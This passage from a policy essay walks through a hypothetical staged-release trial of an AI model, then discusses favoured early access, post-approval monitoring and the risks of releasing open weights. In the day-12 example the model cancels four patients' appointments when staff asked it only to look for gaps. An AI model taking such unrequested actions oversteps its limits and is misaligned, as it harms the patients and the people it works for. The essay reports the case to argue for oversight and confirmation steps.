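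On **day 8**, the organisations begin making about 1,000 requests a day each. Another 70,000 subscribers have agreed to take part. Half, chosen at random, get the new model and the rest keep the old one. Each subscriber sends about 10 messages a day.

On day 12, a clinic reports that the model cancelled four patients' appointments when staff had asked it only to look for gaps in the diary. The plan lists unauthorised actions that affect outsiders as a reason to pause, so the company cuts off the model's access to calendars that afternoon, while everything else continues.

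By day 17, the company has added a step that asks for confirmation, and the model handles the same requests correctly. Ten organisations get the calendar feature back that day.

**Day 24.** In the past week, 24 people using the old model and 27 using the new one showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The difference could easily be due to chance. A trial of this size can detect a doubling of the rate, but not a 50% increase.

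By day 30, the trial has produced about 8.8 million uses. By the usual detection formula, a serious failure that hasn't appeared, and that someone would have noticed if it had, probably happens less than once in 2.9 million uses. The agency permits general release and keeps the confirmation step as a condition.

**Day 50.** The company learns from public use that the model gives poor debt advice in Portuguese. It will settle the next design in 10 days.

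The trial caught the calendar fault 18 days before the public had the model, but missed the Portuguese fault because few participants spoke Portuguese. If the agency had extended the hold to day 60, the lesson from the Portuguese fault would have come on day 80, too late for the successor, while the calendar lesson would still have come on day 12.

### Favoured customers, formalities and staff

In this example, 50 organisations have the model for 22 days before their competitors do. RUSI argues that giving the US government early access may also benefit companies commercially, since it can help them win contracts. Admitting competing firms together, and telling the public how the organisers chose them, would reduce the 50 organisations' advantage but not remove it. RUSI also objects that American control of early access leaves out allies, so the same criteria should apply to foreign applicants,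 who would also have helped with the Portuguese.

The developer may also want a long trial. Commey points out that controlled access protects subscription revenue and keeps customers dependent on the provider. The deadline should therefore bind the company too, so that it can't restrict a model to its favourite customers indefinitely and justify this as caution.

Medicine gives some reason to fear that follow-up will become a formality. When the FDA approves a drug early, it requires a later trial to confirm the benefit. *Timing of Confirmatory Trials for Drugs Granted Accelerated Approval* counted 100 such trials that companies had completed or should have completed by September 2021, and 54 were late. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found a monitoring plan for only 9% of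 FDA-registered AI health tools. Companies have less reason to finish a study once they are selling the product, which is an argument for requiring the trial's results before general release. Even then, a reviewer who approves everything adds little. Publishing how often the agency refused or changed a step would show whether this was happening.

Staffing is harder to solve through the wording of a hold. An FDA team for a single application includes a medical officer, a statistician, a pharmacologist, a chemist and several others. ARI notes that no independent private market for checking AI developers exists yet, so the government would have to supply the first reviewers. A fee on each launch could pay for them. The agency could also fully review only the models flagged by the first week's tests and let the others go straight to general release.

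### Weights that nobody can recall

A trial with downloadable weights may end as soon as one participant shares them. In 2022 Stability AI began releasing its image generator Stable Diffusion to researchers. 80 Level reported that academics had to request the weights, as a precaution against misuse. The weights leaked anyway. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 314* cites reports that they appeared on the message board 4chan before the public release date and that users made pornographic deepfakes of celebrities with them. The model ran on consumer graphics cards, so anyone with a gaming computer could use the leaked copy.

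Stability AI was already getting plenty of evidence without releasing the model's weights. Its *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* reports that more than 10,000 beta testers were making 1.7 million images a day. The company could have kept the model on its own servers until it had studied that use. Most outside researchers would have had to wait to examine the weights, though a few could have done so on the company's premises.

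Offering hosted access first is practical even for companies that intend to publish a model's weights. The Chinese company Moonshot opened hosted access to its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and published the weights 11 days later. A rule could require a hosted trial like this, perhaps for 30 days, and let the developer publish the weights only if the reviewer had no serious findings left unresolved.

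A hosted trial can't show how people will alter a model once they have it, or what they'll do after removing its safeguards. Developers need to test this themselves before publication, as OpenAI did when it retrained its gpt-oss models for harmful purposes to see what they could do. The benefit of waiting also depends on which models people can already download. Commey cites an estimate by Britain's AI Security Institute that the leading open models match closed ones released four to seven months earlier. Holding back a model protects very few people if attackers can already download an equivalent, and may mainly delay defenders. A month on the company's own servers is worth the delay if the model would be the first of its kind that anyone could download, because nobody can reverse the release.
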